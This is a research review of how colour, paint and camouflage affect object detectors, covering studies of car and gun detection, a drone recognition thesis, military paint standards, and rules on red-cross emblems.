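How much a hue change matters also depends on what the model has to tell apart. *LucidPPN* (2024) tested classifiers on bird species, many of which differ in plumage. Changing the hue lowered the score of one classifier, PIP-Net, by more than 37%, but did not lower the score of a network that used only shape and texture. The study also found that adding colour to shape and texture helped with natural objects such as birds and flowers. A rifle and a broom differ much more in outline than two sparrows do, so telling them apart should depend less on colour.

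A newer kind of model can also fail when colours change. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a robot controlled by SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The robot had to distinguish red objects from pink ones. It succeeded in 65% of trials under normal lighting and in 20% under lighting chosen to make it fail. However, the lighting affected the background as well as the objects. The task also required colour, so the result is more relevant to a red cross, which colour helps to define, than to a rifle.

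### Recolouring one car

In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) tested object detectors on 1,200 street scenes made with image generators, each containing two cars. For each scene they chose the background and the cars' type, size, position and angle, and they could set each car's colour separately. They made nine versions of each scene so that one badly drawn picture would not count as a failure of the detector. The detectors were trained on ordinary photographs.

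In one scene, a green SUV partly hid a black sports car near a lake. Faster R-CNN, a detector that first selects regions and then classifies them, labelled the sports car a boat. After only the car's colour was changed, the detector labelled it a car with high confidence. Moving the cars so that less of the sports car was hidden also corrected the error. A large version of YOLOv5, another detector, labelled the black car correctly in the original scene.

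In an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), black paint helped. The wrong answers for a small orange city car on a lawn in the rain were "truck" and "bus", but the answer was "car" once the car was black. Black had failed beside the lake, so neither result supports a general rule that dark or bright cars are harder to detect. The lake probably contributed to the answer "boat", and a desert or a playground might similarly influence how a detector classifies a painted rifle.

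In both examples the detector had little information other than colour. The sports car was half hidden in an image 256 pixels wide, and the researchers had shrunk the picture of the orange car by a factor of four. This fits the expectation that colour matters most when an object's score is already low. In both cases the detector drew a box but gave it the wrong class.

Detectors can give very different results on the same images. The 2023 paper describes generated images of a pink coupé, shrunk by a factor of five, in a thundery city. RetinaNet gave the wrong class in all but one of the images, FCOS was wrong in every one, and Faster R-CNN made no errors. The example compared detectors, not colours, so the small size, the viewing angle or the weather may have mattered more than the pink. But it does show that one detector's failure is weak evidence that another will fail.

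A detector with a higher score on a standard benchmark can still do worse on generated scenes. Of the five detectors that Boreiko and colleagues compared in detail, the large YOLOv5 had the highest mean average precision, 54.1% against 46.7% for Faster R-CNN. For the generated scenes, they took the detector's best "car" score for the target in each of the nine versions and subtracted the median from 1, so lower is better. With a required overlap of 50%, Faster R-CNN averaged 11.2% and the large YOLOv5 averaged 31.5%. They broke these figures down by type of car, and sports cars were the hardest for most of the detectors, but their evidence on colour consists of single examples.

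The examples show that colour alone can change a detector's output, but not how often it does, because the researchers were looking for failures and picked out striking ones. The images were also artificial. Boreiko and colleagues tested whether generated scenes are a fair substitute for real ones by cutting cars out of real photographs and moving one in front of the other. As the front car hid more of the one behind it, the detectors' scores changed in much the same way as in the generated scenes, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order throughout. They did not run this test for colour.

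Cars may also be an easy case. Photographs of traffic contain white, black, red and blue cars, so a detector trained on them can learn to ignore paint colour. If nearly all the rifles in a gun detector's training images are black, it could depend on colour more than these car detectors did, although a rifle's distinctive outline may compensate.

### What gun datasets record

Many public detectors are first trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Its 80 classes include "knife" but no firearm, so a detector trained only on COCO can't label a gun. Developers have to train it further on pictures of guns, and what the developers know about the colours of those guns depends on how people labelled the pictures.

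Corral-Sanz et al. (2024) assembled 5,924 pictures of guns for *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*. About half show handguns and come from a public collection by the DaSCI institute at the University of Granada. The others show long guns (rifles, shotguns and machine guns) and come from Google Images and stock photograph websites. Each gun is marked with a box and labelled as a handgun or a long gun. Nearly 92% of the pictures contain one gun, and the rest contain two or three.

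For one experiment they added another public collection, Localization of Firearm Carriers (LFC), which has 3,128 images of people with guns. They say the crowds vary in density and some of the guns are partly hidden. They don't mention gun colour when describing either collection, and they don't report results by colour.

Without colour labels, a developer can calculate recall for handguns and for long guns, but not separately for black and tan rifles. A failure confined to a few tan rifles would therefore go unnoticed. The developer also does not know how many tan rifles the training data contained.

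The source of the training pictures also matters, because stock photographs often show a gun in good light, large in the frame and against a plain background. The researchers behind the Granada collection had already found that their pistol classifier treated white backgrounds as part of the gun. A detector trained on such pictures may learn the usual colour and setting of guns together, and a painted rifle in a wood differs in both.

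### Distorted pictures of guns

Corral-Sanz et al. trained a medium-sized YOLOv5 detector on 70% of their pictures and tested it on 892 others containing 1,024 guns. They distorted only the test pictures, but the training software made random colour adjustments of its own, which may have made the detector less dependent on colour. The confidence threshold was 0.5, and a predicted box had to overlap the marked one by at least 45%. The table gives recall in per cent under some of the distortions.

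| Change to the test pictures | Handguns | Long guns | All guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 92.2 | 83.2 |
| Strongest blur | 65.9 | 87.1 | 76.5 |
| Strong darkening | 63.0 | 80.7 | 71.9 |
| Strongest darkening | 50.6 | 60.4 | 55.5 |
| Shrinking, then coarse enlargement | 41.8 | 53.0 | 47.4 |
| 1% of pixels turned black or white | 40.8 | 71.5 | 56.2 |
| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 5.0 | 25.3 | 15.1 |

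Darkening most resembles a change of paint, because it alters the gun's brightness but keeps its shape. The images were darkened by expressing each pixel value as a fraction between 0 and 1 and raising it to the power of 1.5 for the mildest setting, 3 for the strong one and 5 for the strongest. Raising a fraction to a power above 1 makes it smaller, so every shade between black and white gets darker, while pure black and pure white stay the same.

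In the earlier example of a black rifle with a brightness of 30 against a uniform of 110, the difference of 80 falls to about 62 at the mildest setting, 20 at the strong setting and 4 at the strongest, where both are almost black. Recall for all guns fell from 83.2% to 81.3%, 71.9% and 55.5% at the same three settings. The detector therefore lost very little recall when brightness changed moderately, but a great deal once mid-toned scenes had almost no contrast left.

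This pattern suggests that a weak outline hinders a gun detector more than a modest change of shade does. But the brightness figures describe one imagined rifle, and contrast varied widely in the real test pictures. A black gun on a white background keeps its full contrast at every setting, which may be why the detector still found more than half the guns in the darkest pictures. Darkening also makes black guns blacker, whereas a change towards tan, green or white would be more interesting. And it darkens the whole scene, so a dark rifle looks no more unusual against its surroundings.

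The random black and white pixels reduced recall the most. Changing one pixel in a hundred reduced recall for handguns from 74.1% to 40.8%, and changing five in a hundred reduced it to 5.0%. A person would still recognise most of those guns easily. The result fits other evidence that convolutional networks rely on small-scale patterns, but it is weak evidence that speckled paint would hide a gun. The noise affected every part of the image and broke up the edges of everything in it, whereas camouflage paint covers only the gun, and its patches are many pixels wide, at least at close range.

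Even the strongest blur, which removes fine detail without adding anything, lowered the detector's performance by only 6.7 percentage points. The detector could evidently work without some of a gun's fine texture, but not with false detail laid over it. If so, a rifle in one flat colour should be easier to detect than one in a busy pattern. The blurred and noisy pictures alone can't confirm this, because their distortions differed in strength as well as in kind.

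Corral-Sanz et al. also ran the same detector on 100 random images from a different source, the LFC collection, without distorting them. Recall for handguns was about the same as before, at 75.9%, but recall for long guns fell from 92.2% to 38.0%. They attribute the poorer results mainly to the collection's much darker backgrounds, against which black rifles would indeed have weak outlines. But other differences may have contributed, because the long guns in the training set came largely from stock photographs, while the LFC images show people in more complicated scenes. The exact figure is also uncertain because the sample had only 50 long guns. Even so, the drop was larger than any caused by the strong darkening, although the guns' colours had not been changed.

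### SPOTR and rifles seen from a drone

*Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, examined whether military recognition software could warn special operations teams about nearby threats. The software, SPOTR, was developed for small drones by the American drone manufacturer AeroVironment and labels people, weapons and vehicles. Clark varied the drone's altitude, its distance from the target, and the number and location of targets, but not their colour.

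The first tests with weapons took place in a computer-generated simulation of a Marine Corps training site, with SPOTR running on the same type of small processor that a drone would carry. In one area, SPOTR detected all six armed people at a distance of 20 metres but none of their weapons, even when the drone descended to 10 metres. In another area with up to 13 armed people, it detected two weapons and classified neither correctly.

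The field test in May 2021 gave a very different result. Three people walked around a scout camp in Virginia, two of them carrying imitation M4 rifles, while a quadcopter with a simple wide-angle camera flew overhead. At 10 metres, SPOTR detected both rifles in all three areas of the camp (a gravel field, a patch of scrub and trees, and some ground around a building). It detected no weapons above 15 metres, although Clark's requirement was 200 metres.

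Two imitation rifles are too few to establish a detection rate, and they provide no evidence about other colours. The results at different distances show how hard a test of painted rifles would be to interpret. At 10 metres this version of SPOTR detected every rifle, so paint might lower the scores without causing a miss. At 20 metres it detected none, so paint could not lower recall further. An effect on recall would be visible only in a narrow range between these distances, where the detector finds some rifles and misses others.

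The difference between SPOTR's results in the simulator and at the scout camp is also a reason to be careful with tests that use computer graphics. SPOTR was trained on real images, and Clark cautions that its performance in the simulator may not match its performance outdoors. It missed nearly all the simulated rifles, so recolouring them tan and reporting that it missed those would have shown nothing about the effect of colour. It had no such difficulty with simulated people at close range, so a simulation can be adequate for testing one class and useless for another.

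Clark's results for people give some indirect evidence about how backgrounds affect detection. On the gravel, SPOTR detected all three people out to 30 metres. In the scrub, it detected all three at 20 metres, two at 25 and none at 30. Clark suggests that the gravel provided more contrast, and he also reports that shadows made people and weapons harder to detect. Bushes also hid parts of people's bodies, so the comparison doesn't isolate contrast. Still, the results suggest that a rifle of any colour is easier to miss in shaded vegetation than on open gravel. A researcher who compared a black rifle on gravel with a green one in scrub could easily mistake the effect of the background for an effect of paint.

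### False alarms and dark objects

A gun detector that treated darkness as strong evidence of a gun should mistake more dark objects for guns, and it might raise more false alarms when a whole scene gets darker. Results from Corral-Sanz et al. provide a rough test. Their detector produced 73 false positives on the original pictures and fewer at all three darkening settings (44, 55 and 63).

This is weak evidence that darkness alone wasn't enough to make the detector report a gun. The darkening also removed contrast, which may have prevented false alarms as well as correct detections. Some of the false positives were real guns assigned the wrong class, such as a handgun labelled as a long gun, so the counts don't cleanly measure how often harmless objects set off the detector.

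By contrast, false positives rose from 73 to 240 when Corral-Sanz et al. covered 30% of each picture with a single black square. Several smaller squares with the same total area produced about 200. The detector may have mistaken the edges of the squares for parts of guns. It is at least as likely that the squares hid parts of real guns, so the detector's boxes around the visible parts overlapped the marked boxes too little and counted as false positives.

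These counts can't be used to estimate how often a security camera would raise a false alarm, because every picture in the collection contains a gun, while a camera in a school corridor may never film one. If software checked one image a second and was wrong in only one image out of 10,000, staff would still receive eight or nine false alarms a day. Developers can reduce that number by raising the confidence threshold, but the detector would then miss the guns with the lowest scores. If unusual paint lowers a gun's score, raising the threshold makes the detector more likely to miss guns painted that way.

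In October 2025 a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alarm over a student holding a bag of crisps, and police officers handcuffed him before finding that he had no gun. A printed crisp packet doesn't look like black metal, which suggests that an object can trigger a false alarm without having a gun's usual colour. The incident doesn't show what caused the error, and the outline of the folded bag, the position of his hands or poor light might each have been enough. Testing whether colour played a part would require filming the same pose with bags of several colours and comparing the scores.

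Making a detector ignore colour will probably also cause more false alarms. A bright orange water pistol may have nearly the same shape as a real pistol, and its colour is one of the best signs that it is a toy. A detector that uses colour this way will raise fewer alarms over toys, but it may miss a working gun 3D-printed in orange plastic. If it ignores colour, it should find the printed gun but will probably report the water pistol too.

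Many older rifles and shotguns have wooden stocks, so most gun detectors have probably been trained on some brown guns. Chrome pistols may be harder to detect because they reflect their surroundings and have no fixed colour for a detector to learn. These are predictions from how detectors work. Testing them would require photographs of the same model of gun in each finish, with the same pose, distance, light and background. Neither the study by Corral-Sanz et al. nor Clark's evaluation of SPOTR includes such a comparison for wood, chrome or painted guns.

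## What colours do armies prescribe for equipment and medical emblems?

A test of painted guns should use the paints that soldiers apply. The US Army leaves the colour of a camouflaged rifle largely to the soldier, but it sets numerical limits for vehicle paint. The Geneva Conventions prescribe red on white for medical emblems, but armies may cover or remove the emblems. None of these rules comes with detector results, so the points below about detector reliability are inferred from the colours alone.

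### Rifles

In April 2010 the US Army issued Maintenance Information Message (MIM) 10-040, which gave instructions for spray-painting M16 and M4 rifles. This is almost certainly the text that Molloy and colleagues quoted on the Canberra poster. *Army issues instructions for painting M16s, M4s* (Lopez, 2010) reported that soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had already begun painting their weapons, a practice the Army had neither approved nor forbidden.

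The Army objected to black because it contrasts strongly with a camouflage uniform and is "highly infrared reflective", which can make a weapon look bright through a night-vision device. Soldiers were to use "neutral, non-reflective, and predominantly non-black colors" that matched their surroundings. On light tan sand, for example, a soldier should paint the rifle tan and add a little black to break up its outline. The message was only a guide, and a soldier still needed the unit commander's permission.

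Such a rifle would present a detector with an unusual colour, a weak outline and false edges. But the advice rules out the most unusual colours, such as pink and sky blue, so a developer can prepare for tans, greens and browns even though each soldier will spray a slightly different pattern. A painted rifle probably also keeps some of its original black, because soldiers tape over sensitive parts before painting.

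Painted rifles are likely to be concentrated in particular units, because commanders give permission to paint them. A detector that misses painted rifles could have high recall across the whole army and still find almost no rifles in one unit, so testers should also report recall for each unit.

### Vehicles

The US Army covers its vehicles with chemical agent resistant coatings (CARC), matt paints that protect against chemical contamination and against visual and infrared detection. *TM 43-0139*, an Army painting manual, prescribes a three-colour pattern for combat and support equipment with at least one side larger than 9 square feet (about 0.84 square metres). If no pattern exists yet for an item, painters may cover it in plain green. Rifles are far too small to qualify for a pattern, and the painting procedures don't apply to aircraft.

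The patches are wavy and irregular. According to *TB 43-0209*, an Army technical bulletin, their designers try to cut off sharp corners, avoid straight lines and extend shadows into shapes that resemble vegetation. Each type of vehicle has its own design, which painters copy from drawings of the front, back, top and both sides. On the M113A1, a tracked troop carrier, green covers about 44% of the surface, black 41% and brown 15%. For the desert, painters can replace the green with tan.

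Both documents refer to older coating specifications. *CARC Process Certification* (2023), a form from General Dynamics Land Systems, which builds the Abrams tank, lists newer ones, including MIL-DTL-53039, MIL-DTL-64159 and MIL-PRF-32348. The colour boxes on the form include green, tan, white and black, but not brown. New vehicles may therefore leave the factory in plain green or tan more often than the older manuals suggest. But the form may also apply to single parts, and painters could add a pattern later.

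*MIL-DTL-53039E*, a revision of the first of these specifications, limits how much light each colour may reflect. The table gives the permitted ranges in per cent for visible light and near infrared, the light just beyond visible red that night-vision devices and many camera sensors detect.

| Colour | Visible light | Near infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.0–4.1 | 0–15 |
| Brown 383 | 6.0–8.0 | 8–20 |
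| Green 383 | 6.3–8.3 | up to 60 |
| Woodland Desert Sage | 18.7–22.0 | 15–25 |
| Earth Yellow | 22.8–26.3 | 30–40 |
| Sand | 28.4–32.3 | 55–65 |
| Tan 686A | 36.0–40.0 | 62–72 |

The visible-light figures give a rough estimate of the brightness a camera would record. If a perfectly white surface has a brightness of 255, paint in the middle of each range would measure about 53 for black, 75 for brown, 76 for green and 166 for tan. In the woodland pattern, green and brown are almost equally bright, and green differs from black by 23. Replacing the green with tan raises the difference from black to 113.

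A detector trained on vehicles in woodland colours would then be shown the same patches in the same places, but with edges about five times as strong. If the M113A1 kept its proportions of the three colours, it would also reflect more than three times as much light overall. On sand, the tan patches would tend to blend into the ground and leave the black ones as separate dark blobs. In a street, that contrast might make the vehicle conspicuous.

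*MIL-DTL-53039E* also limits gloss and fading. Most camouflage colours may have a gloss of at most 1.0 when measured at 60 degrees, on a scale where polished black glass scores about 100. A freshly painted vehicle therefore has few bright highlights, and its colour in a photograph varies less with camera angle than a shiny object's does. After accelerated weathering in a laboratory, a colour must stay within 2.5 NBS units, a measure of visible colour difference, of its nominal value. That is only a few steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

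The range of colours is also small. A list of approved coatings from the US Defense Logistics Agency includes black, brown 383, green 383, olive drab and tan 686A. Other armies have similar schemes. Germany, for example, paints its vehicles bronze green, leather brown and tar black. *Katalog chinnih standartiv NATO*, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's catalogue of NATO standards in force, lists AEP-31, a reference document on colours for disruptive camouflage.

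If several armies use similar colours, a detector trained on one army's vehicles is more likely to find another's, but less able to tell the two armies apart by their paint.

### The same paint in near infrared

A camera that registers near infrared records a different pattern on the same vehicle. Green 383 reflects about 7% of visible light but may reflect up to 60% of near infrared. It must also meet a minimum ratio of 5.2, most likely between its reflectance in near infrared and in visible red. The reflectance of living leaves rises similarly steeply, so green paint without this rise would look dark against foliage through a night-vision device.

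Brown and black paint stay dark in near infrared, where they may reflect at most 20% and 15% of the light, respectively. On an M113A1 in woodland colours, the green patches would therefore look light, while the brown and black ones would merge into dark areas covering 56% of the surface. In visible light, green and brown are the two colours with nearly the same brightness, so the borders a detector can use depend on the camera as well as the paint.

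Most colour cameras have a filter that blocks near infrared, so this is mainly a problem for night cameras. Daylight photographs don't show a detector how vehicles look in near infrared, even if the training set includes thousands of vehicles in the same paint. The developer could add images from the night camera to the training set.

The Army objected to black rifles because it considered black highly infrared reflective, yet the limits allow black vehicle paint to reflect at most 15% of near infrared. The two are compatible because materials that look equally black to a person can differ greatly in near infrared. A rifle's factory finish may reflect it strongly, while the vehicle paint contains pigments that absorb it. Two guns that a developer would label "black" could therefore look different to a night camera.

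### Red on white

Medical emblems, unlike camouflage, use colours meant to make people and vehicles easy to recognise. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 prescribes a red cross on a white ground for the medical services of armed forces and also recognises the red crescent. *Emblem*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), collects the treaty articles. Medical personnel wear the emblem on the left arm, and medical services display it on flags and equipment. Annex I to Additional Protocol I, which was added to the Conventions in 1977, also prescribes red on white. Under the annex, the emblem should be as large as appropriate and visible from as many directions and as far away as possible, particularly from the air.

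The treaties give no colour measurements for the red of the emblems, and their drawings of the cross and crescent are only for guidance. The annex that contains the drawings does define the recommended blue for flashing lights on medical vehicles, using three equations, and it gives a rate of 60 to 100 flashes per minute. Hospital ships must be white with dark red crosses, so the correct red may be different on a ship than on an ambulance. A detector for emblems therefore has to accept a range of reds, whereas one for US vehicles could in principle learn each paint to within a few per cent.

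Under Article 5 of Annex I, the red part of the emblem "should be painted on top of black primer paint" to help infrared instruments identify it. Many red pigments reflect near infrared almost as well as white paint does, so a red cross can nearly disappear in a night camera's image. The black primer absorbs near infrared that passes through the red.

Suppose white paint reflects 80% of near infrared, and red paint reflects 70% over a white primer but only 20% over a black one. With these invented numbers, the black primer increases the difference between cross and background from 10 percentage points to 60. Two crosses that look the same by day could therefore give a detector very different edges at night. The annex only recommends the black primer, so a developer can't assume that every cross has it. A thermal camera records heat instead of reflected light, so a painted cross may be invisible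 to it over either primer.

Two further provisions could apply to detection software. Under Article 18 of the Protocol, each party to a conflict must "endeavour" to adopt methods that make it possible to recognise medical units displaying the emblem. Annex I also invites states to agree on extra signals that use new technology. One could reasonably argue that an army which uses a detector to find targets should also train it on the emblem, although a duty to endeavour is weak and the drafters did not have neural networks in mind.

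### Covered, removed and subdued emblems

Annex I states that the right to protection comes from the Conventions and the Protocol, not from the Annex's own rules, so a medic without an emblem is still protected. Armies must make the emblems of medical units clearly visible only "in so far as military considerations permit", and the responsible authorities may regulate how detectable an emblem is.

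Chatham House, a research institute in London, gives two reasons for not displaying the emblem. A bright red cross may reveal the position of a camouflaged front-line unit. In some recent conflicts, armed forces and medical organisations also feared that the emblem attracted fire. After Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and personnel in Afghanistan, Danish forces advised their medical personnel not to display it.

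The NATO agreement STANAG 2931 sets out who has the authority to camouflage medical emblems on land. Edition 4, from 2018, replaced NATO's *Orders for the Camouflage of the Red Cross and Red Crescent* (1998). The detailed procedures are probably in ATP-79, a NATO publication with almost the same title.

NATO's current medical doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Medical Support* (2026), refers commanders to ATP-79. A commander at the appropriate level may authorise the masking of emblems but not mandate it, and must first consult medical and legal advisers and weigh the benefits and risks. A footnote in the previous edition, NATO's *AJP-4.10 Allied Joint Doctrine for Medical Support* (2019), explains that commanders cannot mandate masking because it depends on each country's own laws and regulations.

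The 2019 edition allowed masking when an opponent did not respect the protected status of medical units. The 2026 edition no longer states that condition, so masking could become more common, for instance when a commander wants to hide a medical post from drones.

Countries' reservations to NATO doctrine also show how practice differs. In 2019 Germany reserved the right to camouflage or remove emblems on the order of a commander at brigade level or above, after medical and legal advice. The 2026 doctrine lists no reservations from Germany, though the list may be incomplete.

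The United Kingdom entered its reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Medical Doctrine for Medical Evacuation* (2018), which otherwise requires dedicated medical transports to carry a clearly marked emblem. Where non-state groups pose a threat, British commanders may remove the red cross from an ambulance and mount a weapon on it, but the vehicle may never carry both. According to the reservation, the armed vehicle and its occupants lose the protection that the emblem "would otherwise confer". This wording suggests that the emblem creates the protection, which is hard to reconcile with Annex I. The vehicle more likely loses protection because of the mounted weapon, since NATO's 2019 doctrine did not permit medical personnel to use mounted weapons while they had protected status.

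A subdued emblem uses dark or low-contrast colours so that nearby soldiers can recognise a medic without the emblem making the medic conspicuous from far away. The treaty articles don't include a subdued version, so on a literal reading, a black cross on olive cloth is not the protective emblem.

The ICRC's view of subdued emblems is less clear. Its *Study on the Use of the Emblems* (2011) covers 51 questions, none specifically about subdued colours. One concerns the conditions under which the ICRC may decide to use no emblem, so it evidently accepts that leaving the emblem off can be justified. The study's general aim was to strengthen the emblem's protective value, which depends on people being able to recognise it.

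A detector can't find a red cross that an ambulance crew has covered, and better training won't change that. When no "red cross" label appears on the screen, the operator can't tell whether the detector missed an emblem or the vehicle shows none. Because NATO commanders can permit masking but not impose it, a multinational convoy might include both marked and unmarked ambulances. An operator who has learned to rely on the label could wrongly treat the unmarked ones as lawful targets.

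A subdued emblem is different because its shape is still visible at close range. Software might recognise it if the training images included such emblems, but the low contrast would make this harder from a distance.

### Does a published standard help a detector?

A developer can use the permitted colours and pattern drawings in the vehicle rules to create training images of an M113A1 in the right paint without having a photograph of one. Since each type of vehicle has its own pattern, a detector could learn to use the arrangement of patches as a clue to the type. Few civilian lorries have such patterns, so camouflage paint could also help a detector recognise a vehicle in a car park as military.

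But that would be a shortcut, and it would fail in predictable cases. A detector that relied on a woodland pattern might miss a plain tan truck, and it might raise a false alarm over a hunter's pick-up in camouflage colours.

Vehicles in use also differ from the standard. The limit on fading applies to laboratory samples, not to a hull after several years outdoors. The Army accepts scuffs, lightened surfaces and slight colour mismatches after touch-ups, which *TB 43-0209* describes as hardly noticeable except from close up. That is a judgement about human observers. Mud can hide the pattern on the lower hull, and nets can cover most of the rest. The Army recommends adding branches, shrubs and grass because it does not regard pattern painting as a "cure-all".

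Repainting takes time too. The Army allows only workshops with suitable equipment to repaint a whole vehicle, while ordinary units may only touch up the paint. A vehicle that moves quickly from a forest to a desert may therefore arrive in the wrong colours. In a long war, crews may also use whatever paint they can find, and developers can't easily predict those colours from a published standard.

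A change in light can alter a vehicle's brightness as much as a change in paint. Open shade is often about five times darker than direct sunlight, so tan paint that reflects 38% of the light would look about as bright in the shade as green 383 does in the sun. A detector that works in both sun and shade can already cope with brightness differences this large, which is some reason to expect it to cope with a repainted vehicle. But repainting changes the vehicle's contrast with its background, while shade usually darkens both.

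The designers of these paints and patterns had human observers and infrared devices in mind, so any effect on a neural network is accidental.

A training set made up mainly of civilian photographs may contain many black rifles and clean white ambulances, but few camouflaged vehicles and hardly any tan rifles or subdued emblems. A detector's developer can look up the missing vehicle colours in the standards. There is only general advice to match rifles to their surroundings, so the developer would have to collect or create examples in a range of plausible paints.

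## How well do detectors find soldiers and vehicles in ordinary camouflage?

In published tests, an ordinary detector found most people in camouflage clothing if they were tall enough in the image. Detectors had more trouble with vehicles under branches or nets, largely because similar types became hard to tell apart. These tests covered uniforms and vehicles directly, but none reported separate results for weapons. Much more research has been done on finding camouflaged objects in photographs, most of which show animals.

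### Camouflaged object detection

Models built for the research task called "camouflaged object detection" score each pixel instead of drawing boxes, so they are not object detectors in the usual sense. Each score is between 0 and 1 and reflects how strongly the pixel seems to belong to a hidden object. Testers compare the resulting map with a hand-drawn outline. In the standard version of the task, the model doesn't have to name the object, so it can get full marks without telling a soldier from an owl.

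The table lists the main collections of photographs.

| Collection | Images with a camouflaged object | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| COD10K | 5,066 | animals |
| NC4K | 4,121 | mostly natural camouflage |
| CAMO++ | 2,700 | people and over 90 animal species |
| CAMO | 1,250 | animals, body painting, military camouflage |
| CHAMELEON | 76 | animals |

Soldiers appear mainly in the CAMO dataset and its extension, CAMO++. *Depth Awakens* (2024) lists military camouflage among CAMO's subjects, and *Camouflaged Instance Segmentation In-The-Wild* (2021) reports that the search terms for CAMO++ included "soldier" as well as "body-painting". The totals don't show how many of the people are soldiers. COD10K's pictures come from photography websites, and *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (2023) describes the camouflaged ones as showing animals. CHAMELEON's pictures came from an internet search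 for "camouflaged animals", according to *A Survey of Camouflaged Object Detection and Beyond* (2024).

Researchers usually report four scores, which *Deep Texture-Aware Features for Camouflaged Object Detection* (2021) lists as the structure-measure, the enhanced-measure, the weighted F-measure and the mean absolute error. The mean absolute error is the average difference per pixel between the model's map and the correct one, so lower is better. If a hidden soldier covers 20,000 pixels of a one-megapixel photograph, and the model marks 15,000 pixels, 12,000 of them on the soldier, it has wrongly marked 3,000 pixels and missed 8,000, for an error of 11,000 divided by a million, or 0.011. But a model that marked nothing would score 0.020, which also looks excellent.

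The other three scores guard against this. An F-measure combines precision and recall. Here those are 80% and 60% of pixels, which gives 0.69 if both count equally. The weighted version counts pixel errors more or less heavily depending on where they fall. The structure-measure compares the overall layout of the marked area with the correct one, and the enhanced-measure combines pixel-by-pixel agreement with averages over the whole image. None of these figures can be converted into average precision, so they don't show whether a specialised model would find more soldiers than a general detector such as YOLO.

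The benchmarks have changed little. *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) trains on 3,040 images from COD10K and 1,000 from CAMO, and tests on the remaining images from those two collections plus NC4K and CHAMELEON. A record score in 2026 therefore mostly means that a model is better at outlining animals. Some researchers add military images. *Deep Texture-Aware Features* included 600 training images from CPD1K, a collection of camouflaged people, but still tested on the usual benchmarks.

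Photographers also tend to keep an animal in focus and prominent in the frame. A model could learn to rely on these habits, which would not help it search drone video.

### A hidden object in every picture

The usual test barely measures false alarms. COD10K also has 3,000 pictures of background only and 1,934 of objects that are not camouflaged, but *ZoomNeXt* (2023) follows the common practice of using only the images with a camouflaged object. Because every test picture contains a hidden object, a model can always mark the most suspicious patch and is never tested on an empty scene. The F-measure would also need a special rule for empty scenes, because they have no object pixels to find and recall would be zero divided by zero.

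Most images taken in the field are empty, like most images from a school corridor camera used to detect guns. If 10 out of 10,000 drone images show a hidden soldier, a model that finds nine of the ten but also marks something in 2% of the empty images produces about 200 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is a soldier. If it marked something in half of the empty images, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms and still get the same score on the usual benchmark.

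Some collections contain material for a fairer test. *CAMotion* (2026) counts 2,800 images without camouflaged objects in CAMO++, slightly more than the 2,700 with them. The collectors checked the images without camouflaged objects by hand to make sure nothing was hidden in them. But ordinary photographs with clearly visible objects are a poor substitute for hours of empty forest, where stumps, shadows and rocks can look like a crouching person.

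Intelligence agencies seem to take this problem more seriously than benchmark designers do. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that examples without the target often matter as much as examples with it. She was director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which examines satellite and aerial images.

### The same soldiers, seen by people and by YOLO

The most detailed comparison of a detector with human observers comes mainly from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a detector's score could replace slow and costly experiments with people. They used YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector not specially trained on camouflage.

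In their first experiment, Van der Burg and colleagues pasted a cut-out of a man in a grey camouflage suit into two photographs, one of bushes and sand and the other of Amsterdam. They moved him around each scene and shrank him to match the distance. In images 1,000 pixels wide, his average score reached 0.8 when he was about 60 pixels tall among the bushes and about 40 pixels tall in the city. These figures suggest that the bushes hid him better, although the researchers conclude the opposite.

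They next put him in suits whose colours came either from the bushes and sand or from the city. The suits were either plain or covered in a fractal pattern, with blotches of many sizes like those in natural scenes. Half of them also had shading that showed the folds and limbs. The man's pose stayed the same, and nothing stood in front of him.

The plain suits scored 0.85 on average and the patterned ones 0.55. Suits in the colours of the surrounding scene averaged 0.63, against 0.77 for suits in the colours of the other scene. Patterns and matching colours both made the man harder to detect, and patterns had about twice the effect.

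The size of the colour effect is less certain for plain suits among the bushes. The article gives an average of 0.46 for the matching colour and 0.88 for the city colour. In the city, the matching plain suit scored 0.84 and the other one 0.93. If the four combinations of plain suit and scene are weighted equally, an overall average of 0.85 would require the 0.46 to be about 0.75, so it may be a misprint.

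Six people then looked at 64 of these images, each shown four times. None had a military background, and two had co-written the study. The observers pressed a key as soon as they saw the man. Then they looked at points closer and closer to him until they could recognise him as a person from the corner of the eye. The man's "conspicuity" is the angle between that point and him, which is large if he stands out.

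The results agreed fairly well with the detector's scores. The rank correlation with score was 0.76 for conspicuity and −0.65 for search time, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. People tended to need longer to find him in images with low scores.

A high correlation doesn't mean the detector was as good as the people. The people pointed to the wrong place in only 4 of 1,536 trials. But they knew a man was always present, and he appeared in only eight places per scene, so they may have remembered some of them. The detector's task was also easier than normal, because the researchers accepted any box with a score above 0.0001. Many weak detections that counted here would not appear on an operator's screen with a threshold of 0.5. The detector raised no false alarms even at this low threshold, which is encouraging, but the test used only two backgrounds.

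The suit with a fractal pattern in bush and sand colours made the man hard for the detector to find in both scenes, although its colours made him easier for people to find in the city. There, the detector gave him a higher score when he was further away. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the dark, high-contrast blotches made an arm or another body part seem to be missing at close range. From further away, the blotches merge into a more even colour and his outline becomes clearer.

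This evidence from a real detector fits the idea that patches can create false edges. It also means the suit can hide someone from a detector without matching the background. The researchers made the pattern to resemble natural scenes, not to mislead YOLO, so it was ordinary rather than adversarial camouflage.

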